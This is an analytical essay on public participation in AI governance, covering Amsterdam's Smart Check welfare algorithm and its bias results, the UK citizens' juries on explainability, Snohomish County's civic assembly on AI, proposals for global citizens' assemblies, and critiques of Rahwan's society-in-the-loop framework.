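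The city could answer that the caseworkers already screening those 970 people had biases of their own. Its tests found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, and the city went ahead. The Participation Council could advise against Smart Check but not stop it. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one complained that the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote.

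The city also had to decide what would count as fair treatment. The original model's results, in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, show how much depended on this:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

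The second row suggests a bias against non-Dutch applicants, who were more likely to face a needless investigation. The third suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, since flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the figures in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It then reweighted past cases in the training data by the applicant's nationality. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationals but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

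In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, enforcement staff checked each flag and other employees made the final decisions on benefits. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also had a new bias against women, who were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and against Dutch nationals, who were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

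The project's manager wanted about one more year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, though the Participation Council had considered their screening discriminatory too.

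The consultation changed Smart Check, but the city did not meet the members' main demand for 20 months, until the pilot produced bad results. By then the city had tried the model on the people the members represented. If the results had been good, the city could have continued over the members' objection.

In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Dutch law requires cities to involve benefit recipients, so Amsterdam set up a new advisory council a year later. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive must explicitly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but need not follow it. The executive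 also appoints the members, and nobody who sat on the old council may join the new one. According to the explanatory notes, this is meant to give other people a turn, but it also excludes those who had learned most from scrutinising Smart Check.

### Unpaid work, cover and limited power

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues argue that machine learning already depends on a great deal of participation that companies neither acknowledge nor pay for. People who identify traffic lights in a picture to prove they are human, for example, may also be labelling training data. Asking affected people to attend design workshops can add to this unpaid work. They also describe "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses a consultation to make a system look legitimate. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to treat participation as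 work, and to build lasting relationships with communities instead of holding one-off sessions.

Lee and colleagues paid their participants $10 an hour, which answers part of the first complaint. Members of Amsterdam's new advisory council receive only an expense allowance, capped at the tax-free limit for volunteers. The second complaint applies to one of the city's own publications, openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to involving residents in AI projects. The guide praises the Participation Council's "valuable input" on Smart Check. It adds that the algorithm "was eventually discontinued" but omits that the council's members had asked the city to abandon it, so a reader could easily conclude that they had supported the project.

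In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues see real benefits in participation, especially for communities that technology has served badly. But because nobody has settled what meaningful participation requires, an organisation can easily co-opt it by inviting people's contributions and using them for its own ends. Birhane and colleagues therefore ask who mainly benefits. In one of their cases, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language, then prevented outside companies from obtaining the recordings. They could refuse because they controlled the data, whereas the Participation Council controlled nothing that Smart Check needed.

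Lee and colleagues concede that a design tool cannot equalise power by itself. Many of the people they most wanted to include lacked free time or reliable access to email and phones, and the researchers planned to recruit them directly in later work. The researchers also argue that full participation is not always necessary. An organisation might reasonably design an algorithm alone if its goal is uncontroversial, such as minimising driving time. It might use people's opinions as advice when it wants to keep control, and build them into the algorithm when it depends on people's trust. This is sensible guidance for an organisation, but the organisation still chooses how much power to give away.

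*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a ledger intended to make participation traceable, enforceable and paid. For Smart Check, such a ledger could have listed both the removal of age and the unmet demand to stop the project. That would have made it harder for the city to describe the consultation as it later did.

A record of this kind would also help researchers measure uptake, meaning how much the body running a system changes it because of public input. Most current evidence is about how organisations consult people. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that projects calling themselves participatory had no shared set of principles. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) compared official guidance with what developers do. The guidance recommends involving people to share power and foresee harm,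 while developers mostly involve them for commercial reasons, such as learning what customers want. Poor uptake can damage later consultations. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" among people whose repeated contributions change nothing.

A veto would guarantee affected people some influence. With one, the Participation Council could have ended Smart Check before the city tested it on live applications. But other people also have a stake in welfare fraud, including the taxpayers who pay for benefits. A veto also favours existing rules. Almost any new rule for allocating kidneys makes some patients wait longer, so if every group of patients had been able to block a change, the old rules would probably have survived.

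## Citizens' juries and assemblies on AI and data

Taxpayers and welfare recipients both have a stake in how a city searches for fraud, and all road users have a stake in how driverless cars divide risk. Designers cannot bring all these people to a workshop, but they can choose a small group by lot from the whole population, pay its members to study the question, and ask them what the authorities should do. A group of a dozen or two is called a citizens' jury, and a larger one is called a citizens' assembly. Both usually advise elected officials rather than replace them.

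### Why let a few people deliberate for everyone?

Lippmann doubted that the public could govern because nobody can be well informed about every policy. Selection by lot reduces this problem because only the people drawn have to study a subject, and they study just one. DemocracyNext, which promotes the method, argues that responsibility for decisions about AI should rotate, since AI affects everyone but nobody can take part in every decision. People can learn a good deal in a few weekends. Jared Mead, a councilmember in Snohomish County, Washington, backed an assembly on AI there in 2026. He says in Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* that the assembly's members probably know more about AI than the councilmembers who will vote on their proposals.

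A poll reaches more people, but most of them answer without having studied the question. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls show only broadly how the public judges proposals to regulate AI. They also give people no chance to hear from one another. In the invented city where 5 per cent of adults depend on surplus food, most of the others mildly preferred short delivery routes and outvoted them. A panel of 40 from the same city would include about two people who rely on the food, and the other members would hear from them before voting. The panel might still choose the short routes, but its members would know how that choice would affect people who depend on the food.

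Members chosen by lot also have less to protect than the usual participants in policy, since they are not seeking re-election and most have no budget or contract at stake. Public meetings are open to everyone but attract people with spare time and strong feelings. In KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a facilitator who used to run consultations for a nearby city says that older, retired homeowners often dominated them and young working families stayed away.

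### From the invitation to the vote

Organisers usually send invitations to random addresses, then draw the panel at random from those who reply, with quotas for characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and place of residence. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the Snohomish organisers posted 15,000 letters and used a program called Panel to pick 40 residents. They also had about 250 invitations delivered by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address.

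Panels need quotas because some groups reply more often than others. Suppose 30 per cent of adults in a county have a degree, but 700 of the 1,000 people who reply to an invitation are graduates. Without quotas, a random draw of 40 of them would produce about 28 graduates, while a panel that mirrors the county needs 12 graduates and 28 non-graduates. With quotas, each graduate who replied has a 1.7 per cent chance of a seat, and each non-graduate a 9.3 per cent chance.

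Quotas correct only for the traits organisers measure. If people who worry about technology are more likely to respond to the invitation, they will be overrepresented among both graduates and non-graduates, and the panel will look representative but be more worried about technology than the public. Organisers can reduce this self-selection by paying members and providing child care, so that fewer people refuse for practical reasons. They can also add a quota for opinions on the subject. Neither measure brings in people who would not give up several weekends under any terms.

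The panel spends its first sessions learning. Members hear and question specialists, some neutral and some arguing for a position. Facilitators then split the members into small groups and change the groups often, so that confident speakers do not dominate. At Snohomish, some exercises began in pairs for people who were not ready to speak to a whole table. In 2024, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. It chose 447 people and seated them at tables of ten. According to Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, an idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine people at the table, and AI just helped run the discussion. That July, Taiwan's legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who their advertisers are.

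Finally the members vote, usually in secret, and hand their conclusions to whoever convened them.

### The UK juries on accuracy and explanation

Two citizens' juries met in February 2019 to consider a tradeoff between explanation and accuracy in AI. Some AI systems can give reasons for their decisions, while others make fewer mistakes but work in ways nobody can follow. Researchers at the University of Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, wanted advice for new guidance on explaining AI decisions. They asked the jurors, "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?"

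van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe the design. One jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry, each with 18 members who sat for five days and received £500 plus £25 for expenses. Both heard the same evidence from the same witnesses under the same two facilitators. A panel of three outsiders with no interest in the outcome checked the materials for bias towards either answer.

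The jurors had answered advertisements, nearly all of them on a job website, so they were not a random sample of the population. The organisers chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the public's views on automated decisions, using an earlier survey of 2,074 adults. In both the jury and the survey, 64 per cent were uncomfortable with full automation.

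On the third and fourth days the jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and judging whether an offender should be sent to rehabilitation or prosecuted. For each use, they chose among three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. The second was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than any expert but gave no explanation. The accuracy figures were invented to make the choice clear.

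| Use of AI | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, the jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanation. They reasoned that a correct diagnosis saves lives and that better matching wastes fewer kidneys. One juror noted that stroke patients seldom ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. Another compared a kidney patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. Some jurors still worried that doctors would rely on the machine and lose their skills, and others asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake.

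Jurors valued explanations more when people could act on them. A rejected job applicant who learns the reason can do better next time. Accuracy also counted for less in hiring because jurors doubted that there was one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they thought reasons could help an offender change and let others challenge an unfair decision. They also suspected that hiring and criminal justice data reflected past prejudice, which people could detect more easily in an explainable system. A few jurors instead preferred the opaque system because they thought it would remove the biases of individual officers.

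The criminal justice vote produced no majority. Fifteen jurors chose full explanation, and the other 21 chose more accurate systems, 13 with partial explanation and eight with none. Partial explanation would have beaten full explanation by 21 votes to 15 if the eight who chose the opaque system preferred partial to full explanation. It would also have beaten the opaque system by 28 to 8 if those who chose full explanation preferred partial explanation to none. In that case, a regulator who reported only first choices would have missed that most jurors preferred partial explanation to each alternative.

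The two juries voted similarly on three of the uses but differed on recruitment. The Manchester jurors split evenly, six for each system, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose partial explanation. The outcome can therefore depend on who serves on the jury. If the regulator had seen only Coventry's votes, it would have found a strong consensus on recruitment.

The evidence jurors heard may have contributed to the difference between health care and the other fields. On health, they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker for stroke patients. On recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from agency staff and experts who might use such systems, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They also acknowledge that a simple, explainable model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. The jurors could not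 ask for both accuracy and explainability because the question assumed a trade-off between them.

The survey study *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* asked about a similar tradeoff, but its respondents had read only short definitions. They prioritized accuracy, as the juries did for health care but not for criminal justice. Surveys cost far less than juries, and one may be enough for a regulator who needs only the general ranking. The juries also gave reasons, which a regulator can use to judge cases that nobody voted on. For example, a bank that refuses a loan resembles an employer more than a hospital, because the applicant could use an explanation to improve the next application.

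The regulator used the findings in guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Under the guidance, organisations should be transparent and accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the system's effect on people. The advice about context is close to the distinction the jurors drew. Van der Veer and colleagues go further and argue that a legal right to an explanation in every case might not serve citizens' interests. A study of 36 people is weak support for that conclusion, but it does count against assuming that the public shares professionals' priorities. In a survey of 170 physicians, 88 per cent preferred AI that explains itself, although they were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for it.

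### Who convenes the panel

The Information Commissioner's Office helped to commission the juries and could use their findings in the guidance it was writing on the same subject. Other panels have been less closely connected to a decision. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council to consider technologies such as facial recognition. The council's 50 members deliberated for about 60 hours and made 30 recommendations, including stronger regulation and independent oversight. The institute had chosen the subject itself and could not change the law. It commissioned a legal review, which also recommended new legislation in 2022.

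Belgium's government had more authority but consulted the public late. While it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, it brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends and asked how the EU should deal with AI. The panel began work in February, but negotiators had settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act the previous December. The panel could still advise on how governments applied the law, but it had little chance to influence its content.

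The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* similarly warns that online consultations can attract plenty of activity without influencing anything unless an institution has committed to act. That commitment can be limited to answering each recommendation with reasons. The authority then keeps its power to refuse, but it cannot ignore the panel without breaking its word.

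### Snohomish County's assembly

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, made a roughly similar commitment. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to use a civic assembly, and two council members, Republican Nate Nehring and Democrat Jared Mead, suggested AI as the subject. Reporters had found that nearby city governments were using ChatGPT to write speeches, policies and replies to residents. According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), the council was expected to hold public hearings on the assembly's proposals and then state which ones it would adopt and why.

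The organisers describe the county, which has over 870,000 people, as the largest place in the United States to have held such an assembly. They selected 40 residents, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations, after three weekends in May and June 2026 and about 40 hours of work. The quotas apply only to the people selected, so dropouts can make such a small group less representative.

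Members received $500 each, or about $12.50 an hour. Forty stipends come to $20,000, and the organisers also had to pay for the mailing, the facilitators and three weekends of sessions. Five charitable foundations covered the bill, but a county whose subject interested no donor would have to pay for its own assembly. The total cost is modest for a county, though no county could spend that much on every software update. The assembly dealt with this by recommending a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify systems by risk and plan their audits.

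The members had less control over the agenda than over their answers. When they learned that the county already used Microsoft's AI assistant, cameras that read licence plates and a tool that prompts emergency call handlers, one asked, "Why are we here?" Several wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres. Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist, complained that facilitators kept steering them back to the set topic. Jillian Youngblood, who directs the organising body, Civic Genius, replied that they had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to append them to the final report.

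The choice of witnesses was also contentious. The members heard from professors, AI company leaders, a former prime minister of Norway and the KNKX reporter whose work had helped prompt the assembly, but not from any county employees. The county executive's office had kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department. Several members wanted to question the employees whose work they were regulating. Without that testimony, the members had less practical knowledge of how the tools were used.

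A recommendation needed 80 per cent of the votes. The members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. They recommended, among other things, that humans make all final decisions, that staff disclose when AI helps them answer residents' emails, and that an employee check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident and offer a way to appeal. The final report has a separate list of proposals that received between 50 and 80 per cent. One proposal, to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace an entire department or type of job, received 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the threshold.

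A high threshold gives some protection against an unlucky draw. If 45 per cent of the county's residents would support a proposal after studying it, 29 randomly chosen residents would approve it by simple majority about 29 per cent of the time. If approval requires 24 votes, the chance falls to about one in 30,000. The real protection is weaker because people who deliberate together influence one another, so their votes are not independent.

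The high threshold favours proposals vague enough for nearly everyone to accept. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, considering the scale of the problem and the tool's efficiency, accuracy and accountability. Few officials would say they do otherwise. Engineers and auditors need specific numbers, such as a maximum error rate, but participants disagreed about what these should be. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others favoured a limit closer to 5 per cent.

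The deliberation also changed some minds. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI, but came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who was enthusiastic about AI when he joined, began to give more weight to its social effects. These changes make it harder to explain why residents who did not take part should accept the result. Those residents did not choose the members and cannot vote them out. The members were roughly representative of the county at first, but by the third weekend they knew things that most residents did not, and their opinions had changed accordingly.

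One reply is that an assembly is meant to change its members' views. If people much like the other residents reached a conclusion after hearing the evidence, the others have some reason to think they would have reached it too. This argument holds only to the extent that the evidence was balanced and the members resembled the public, which is why disputes about witnesses and quotas matter. A second reply is that the assembly only recommends and the elected council decides, so residents who dislike a new rule can still object at a public hearing and vote against the councilmembers who adopt it. This justification is safer, but it leaves the members with no power if the council does nothing.

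The assembly presented its report on 8 July 2026. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition five days later. Recognition is different from the reasoned response that HeraldNet had described. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of a November discussion with Nehring and Mead, mentions the assembly's recommendations but no county rule that came from them. FIDE North America, which specialises in such assemblies, is to evaluate the process, according to the National Civic League.

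### A world assembly on AI

A county can write rules for its own software, but it has no say over the companies that build the most powerful models or the governments that compete to host them. In a 2023 *Fortune* article, the political theorist Hélène Landemore, with Sorota and Tang, proposed using selection by lot to govern AI generally. Landemore and others have since tried to work out how to do this across borders.

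Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put local assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, runs its interim secretariat. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included options for local dialogues that follow a common framework and feed a global report, and for an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to take up AI questions, saving the cost of creating a new assembly each time. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for how the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, could support a citizens' track. By September it was designing a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. The campaign is building demand and methods, and has not yet secured a formal place in any negotiation.

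In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a three-stage plan. AI models would first consult people around the world and draft a set of principles within months. People would then deliberate with one another online and revise the draft. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions. Landemore sees the UN as the natural convener of this global assembly. If time ran out, the world would at least have the first draft.

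Landemore concedes that this draft would have limited legitimacy, since the models' users do not represent humanity and the models themselves are biased. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of discarding them. The comparison is reassuring only if this draft is corrected too, and women waited a very long time for those earlier corrections. No court could enforce the finished principles. They would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades, even though many governments violate it, because others can hold those governments to it.

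A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Tang, took up a more urgent question. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that development of frontier AI, the most capable models, should slow down. But each lab fears its competitors, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and be sure of a hare.

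Suppose a lab gains 4 if both it and its rival slow down, nothing if it slows down alone, and 3 if it races, whatever the rival does. Slowing down is then worthwhile if the lab is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. Nobody has to force the labs to slow down, because each prefers the joint slowdown and only needs to be confident that the other will take part. Now suppose that racing ahead of a rival who has slowed down brings 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better even if the lab is certain that its rival will slow down. Landemore and Tang believe the labs and governments are in the first situation, because a temporary lead is worth little if the race ends in disaster for everyone. Their proposal depends on this, and a government that considers disaster unlikely, or the lead decisive, could disagree.

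The sides can be confident in one another only if they can check what each is doing and have a witness they all believe. Both labs have promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems. Landemore and Tang doubt that this would reassure a rival, because the labs engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds. They instead want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

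However, an assembly of ordinary people could not inspect a model for itself. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a different division of work, in which specialists diagnose technical incidents and officials respond to emergencies. The assembly decides beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do, and judges afterwards whether officials stayed within those limits. Citizens could then set the thresholds that Landemore and Tang do not trust the labs to set. Someone would still have to obtain the technical evidence, and a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust a verdict based on their reports.

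Allocating the seats would also be difficult. By population alone, an assembly of 100 people would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. Americans could object that four people cannot speak for a country where several of the leading labs are based, and people elsewhere could answer that the risks affect them too. Snohomish residents who doubted their assembly could rely on an elected council to review its advice, but the world has no such council, so the governments whose race the global assembly was meant to slow would decide whether to follow its advice.

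## Whether the proposal is too vague to carry out

A regulator applying Rahwan's proposal to the invented fleet of driverless cars could use the tools he suggests for polling the public and auditing the software. But the regulator would first have to decide whom to consult, how much support a crash rule needs, and what the cars should do until a rule has that support. The regulator would also need a way to change the rule later and to respond if a manufacturer refuses to follow it. If the proposal gives no guidance on these matters, a critic can fairly say that it sets a goal without explaining how to reach it.

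### Who belongs to society

Rahwan variously describes the parties to the contract as society as a whole, the stakeholders whom an AI system affects, and the citizens of a government. These groups largely overlap inside one country, but they differ in one of his own examples, the question of how much collateral damage to accept in autonomous warfare. Citizens of the country that sends the weapons can vote on the answer, but the civilians most likely to die live somewhere else. If the contract is among citizens, those civilians have no say. Including everyone affected would require the attacking country to negotiate with them, and Rahwan does not explain how it would do so.

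Commercial systems cross borders too. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that the people an AI system affects should have a say in it, rather than the citizens of one state, because AI depends on transnational networks and data flows. In their view, a medical tool involves relatively few people, a public administration system involves a country's whole population, and ChatGPT involves people all over the world.

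This principle identifies who should be heard but not how to combine their views. Suppose a news feed has 30 million users in one country and 70 million in another. In the smaller country 80 per cent want strict filtering of political rumours, and in the larger one 40 per cent do. If the company pools the votes, strict filtering wins by 52 million to 48 million, and the larger country gets a rule that most of its users oppose. The company could avoid this by giving each country its own setting, but some decisions, such as whether to build a system, must be the same for everybody.

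Who is affected can also depend on the design under negotiation. Cars put few cyclists at risk if they drive only on motorways but many if they drive in cities, so cyclists may not know whether they belong in the negotiation until it is over. A reader who commented on Ito's (2016) blog post raised a similar circular problem, suggesting that machine learning could help select the experts who train a system but asking who would train it to make that selection.

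### What counts as agreement

Besides voting and hypothetical agreement, Rahwan suggests gauging people's readiness for a new pact from their social media posts, and he notes that parts of the traditional social contract are implicit in social norms. A referendum, a philosopher's derivation and a lack of angry posts could therefore all pass for agreement. Rahwan does not rank them or say how large a majority a vote would need. (Whether the philosopher's derivation could bind anyone is a separate dispute.)

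A system can learn what people prefer without anyone agreeing to anything. Saetra et al. (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, make a related complaint about "Democratic AI", a method Koster and colleagues proposed for aligning policy with a population's values. The method uses people's behaviour in economic games to train a system that designs policies. Saetra et al. consider this essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and object to calling it democratic.

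People may also continue to disagree. Rahwan writes that society "must agree" on who gains and who loses, but not what happens if it doesn't. If driverless cars keep the manufacturer's setting while groups representing passengers and pedestrians negotiate, a manufacturer that likes its setting gains from delay. The regulator could instead keep the cars off the road until the groups agree, but then anyone who opposes driverless cars gains by refusing every offer. The contract needs a rule for what happens without an agreement, and any such rule gives one side an advantage before the bargaining starts.

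### Who changes the terms and who enforces them

Rahwan expects the terms of the contract to change, because technology and public values change each other. He writes about "debugging" the contract as well as programming it. A program's owner can usually decide what counts as a bug, but in a contract among millions of people, one group may see a bug in the very concession that persuaded another group to accept it. Rahwan does not say who may reopen the terms, how often, or by what majority. His contract also identifies fundamental rights that an AI system must respect, but he leaves open whether a later majority could remove one.

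Enforcement is a harder problem. Hobbes's sovereign punishes people who break the contract, but in Rahwan's version the algorithm is a sovereign over important parts of people's lives, a "Techno-Leviathan" that society must tame, so somebody needs power over it. Rahwan calls for regulation, and his auditors could discover a breach, but he does not say who can then order a company to change its software, or what happens if it refuses. The comparison with democracy is weakest here, because users of a private algorithm cannot replace its owner the way citizens can replace officials who ignore them.

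*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* asks similar questions about companies: who decides which uses of AI are in the public interest, how to resolve disagreements, and how those who decide account for their choices. It argues that companies' governance arrangements must let the public contest these decisions. People could then challenge a company without first agreeing on what the public interest is, but someone would still need the power to act on their objections.

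### Critics who name the proposal

Comparing Rahwan's article with the decisions a regulator would face reveals these gaps, but published critics who name society-in-the-loop have mostly made other complaints. In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) argue that society-in-the-loop often assumes a single, coherent society with shared values, that it may simply reflect existing power structures, and that in practice it tends to gather people's input without keeping them in deliberation.

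The first complaint is only partly fair. Rahwan starts by asking how to balance competing interests, and his diagram, which Ohren and colleagues reproduce, shows stakeholders with conflicting interests and values. But he also describes his aim as embedding Rousseau's general will in an algorithm, which presumes that a divided public has a general will. Patel (2018) raises the same difficulty from a sympathetic position in *Keeping society in the loop about data ethics and AI*. She writes that there are many "publics" rather than one homogeneous public, so keeping society in the loop means building consensus or negotiating tradeoffs between groups. The complaint about gathering input is stronger, because visitors to the Moral Machine never have to answer anyone who disagrees with them.

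Ohren and colleagues instead propose "democracy-in-the-loop", in which participants repeatedly question and adjust an AI system while they use it. They tested this in 2024 with about 70 people in workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. Each group had to agree on a question before putting it to a chatbot, and could choose which sources the chatbot drew on. Participants in Kraków dismissed government sources, while those in Madrid were wary of the news media. The workshops got people to examine the tool, but the organisers recruited them through partner organisations and an open call, and kept control of the tool's overall design. Democracy-in-the-loop is therefore about as vague as Rahwan's proposal on membership and enforcement.

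Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, object to Rahwan's reasons for involving the public. They read him as valuing participation mainly for its results, and argue that it also matters because it is how developers treat the people they affect as equals. Their evidence is weaker than it appears. The sentence they quote from Rahwan joins a remark about voting methods to one about hypothetical agreement, although he presents the two as alternatives. They also cite an experiment in which people could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants then rated the process as fairer, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman think being heard made the difference, but concede that participants may instead have found that the original division was hard to improve.

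If they are right that people are owed a hearing, vagueness about procedure is a more serious problem, because they have to say what a hearing involves. Someone who cared only about results could leave the procedure open and pick whichever one works.

Maas and Moreno Inglés come closest to addressing the problem of enforcement. They list Rahwan among the writers who support participatory AI but do not examine his work closely. They criticize that literature as a whole for treating law, economics and politics superficially. They argue that people gain little from joining a design process if they cannot refuse the system and the developer sets the terms of their contribution. They want participation to have "teeth", and suggest new regulation, outside audits and other forms of ownership. These measures would give the public actual power over a private owner.

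### Why governments struggle to fill the gaps

A national government is the obvious body to set and enforce the terms, because it already has an electorate, a legislature and courts. In the Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the legal scholars Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq explain why this would be difficult. They write about democratic regulation in general, but Rahwan's proposal would face the same difficulties.

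Cuéllar and Huq give the example of MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It falsely accused 40,000 residents. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the state agency employed only 12 people to resolve fraud allegations, so claimants had little chance of getting a mistake corrected. Cuéllar and Huq conclude that regulators should examine the policy that the software and the institution using it carry out together. A contract that limited only the software's error rate would not have covered the agency's decision to employ so few people.

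They identify several institutional obstacles. Much of the innovation happens inside companies, whose intellectual property rights often keep the results from public view. Patterns of error appear only across thousands of cases, and regulators have no common standard for how much error is too much. Because AI has so many uses, no single agency can oversee it all, and each of the many courts and agencies involved needs expertise it may be unable to afford. Technology firms also lobby heavily, and in 2017 they spent nearly as much on it as the defence and telecommunications industries. Federal officials who fear falling behind China have a further reason to avoid restrictions.

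Cuéllar and Huq argue that controlling AI requires a stronger state, but a state with that capacity can also use AI against its own citizens. They think a government already bound by the rule of law can escape this danger. However, a government cannot postpone AI until its institutions are ready. This paradox also complicates Rahwan's contract, which needs an enforcer strong enough to overrule powerful companies and constrained enough for the public to trust.

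### When an algorithm shapes the people who govern it

The contract also depends on people having preferences that can guide an algorithm. If the algorithm influences those preferences, it helps set the terms of the contract meant to govern it. The scholar Shoshana Zuboff argues that technology companies use intimate data to manipulate what people want and do. Cuéllar and Huq distinguish two worries in arguments like hers. One is that people acquire false beliefs and therefore preferences that are not really their own. The other is that whoever controls the technology has the power to decide which policies the public considers, even if nobody believes anything false.

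Many critics treat AI's influence on people's preferences as the deepest objection to democratic control of AI. Cuéllar and Huq think it may be more manageable than the institutional obstacles. They argue that AI can influence people without controlling them, since someone whose Facebook feed promotes a conspiracy theory can still look for other news. Governments, markets and other people have always shaped preferences, they say, so if such influence made self-government impossible, it would have been impossible long before AI. They worry more that AI hides political choices inside technical ones, as when Michigan pursued austerity through a fraud detector.

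Their reply answers the claim that democratic control is incoherent, but a regulator would still have a measurement problem. Suppose 45 per cent of a news feed's users approve of how it ranks political stories, and a year later 55 per cent do. They may have learned that the ranking works well, or the feed may have shown them fewer stories that criticise it. A regulator could not tell which from the second survey. It could learn more by randomly assigning some users to another ranking and comparing the two groups' opinions. This would show the feed's influence, though people would still have to decide which group's opinions should count.

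Cuéllar and Huq would require companies to disclose what their systems do to people, including how they change users' preferences over time. People could then consider whether they want to change in that way. Someone may click on every outrageous headline and still prefer to become better informed, and that second preference is a better guide to what the person would want from a news feed. Cuéllar and Huq also look to social movements to put pressure on companies and governments, citing the example of some 1,400 mathematicians who called for a boycott of work on predictive policing.

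### A framework, and the rules it borrows

Rahwan can reply to the charge of vagueness that he never claimed to supply a procedure. He calls society-in-the-loop a "conceptual framework" and ends with a "call-to-arms" to build the institutions and tools it needs. Critics can hardly blame him because those institutions do not exist yet. But the reply also makes the proposal hard to test, because a supporter can always blame a failed consultation on organisers who put society in the loop badly.

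Another reply comes from his comparison with human government. Democracies work even though no rule specifies how much a newspaper campaign should sway a minister. However, they also have precise rules. An electoral roll determines who may vote, a constitution determines how many votes an amendment needs, and a court can order an official to obey the law. Newspapers and campaigners can press their case informally because formal rules and courts settle the dispute.

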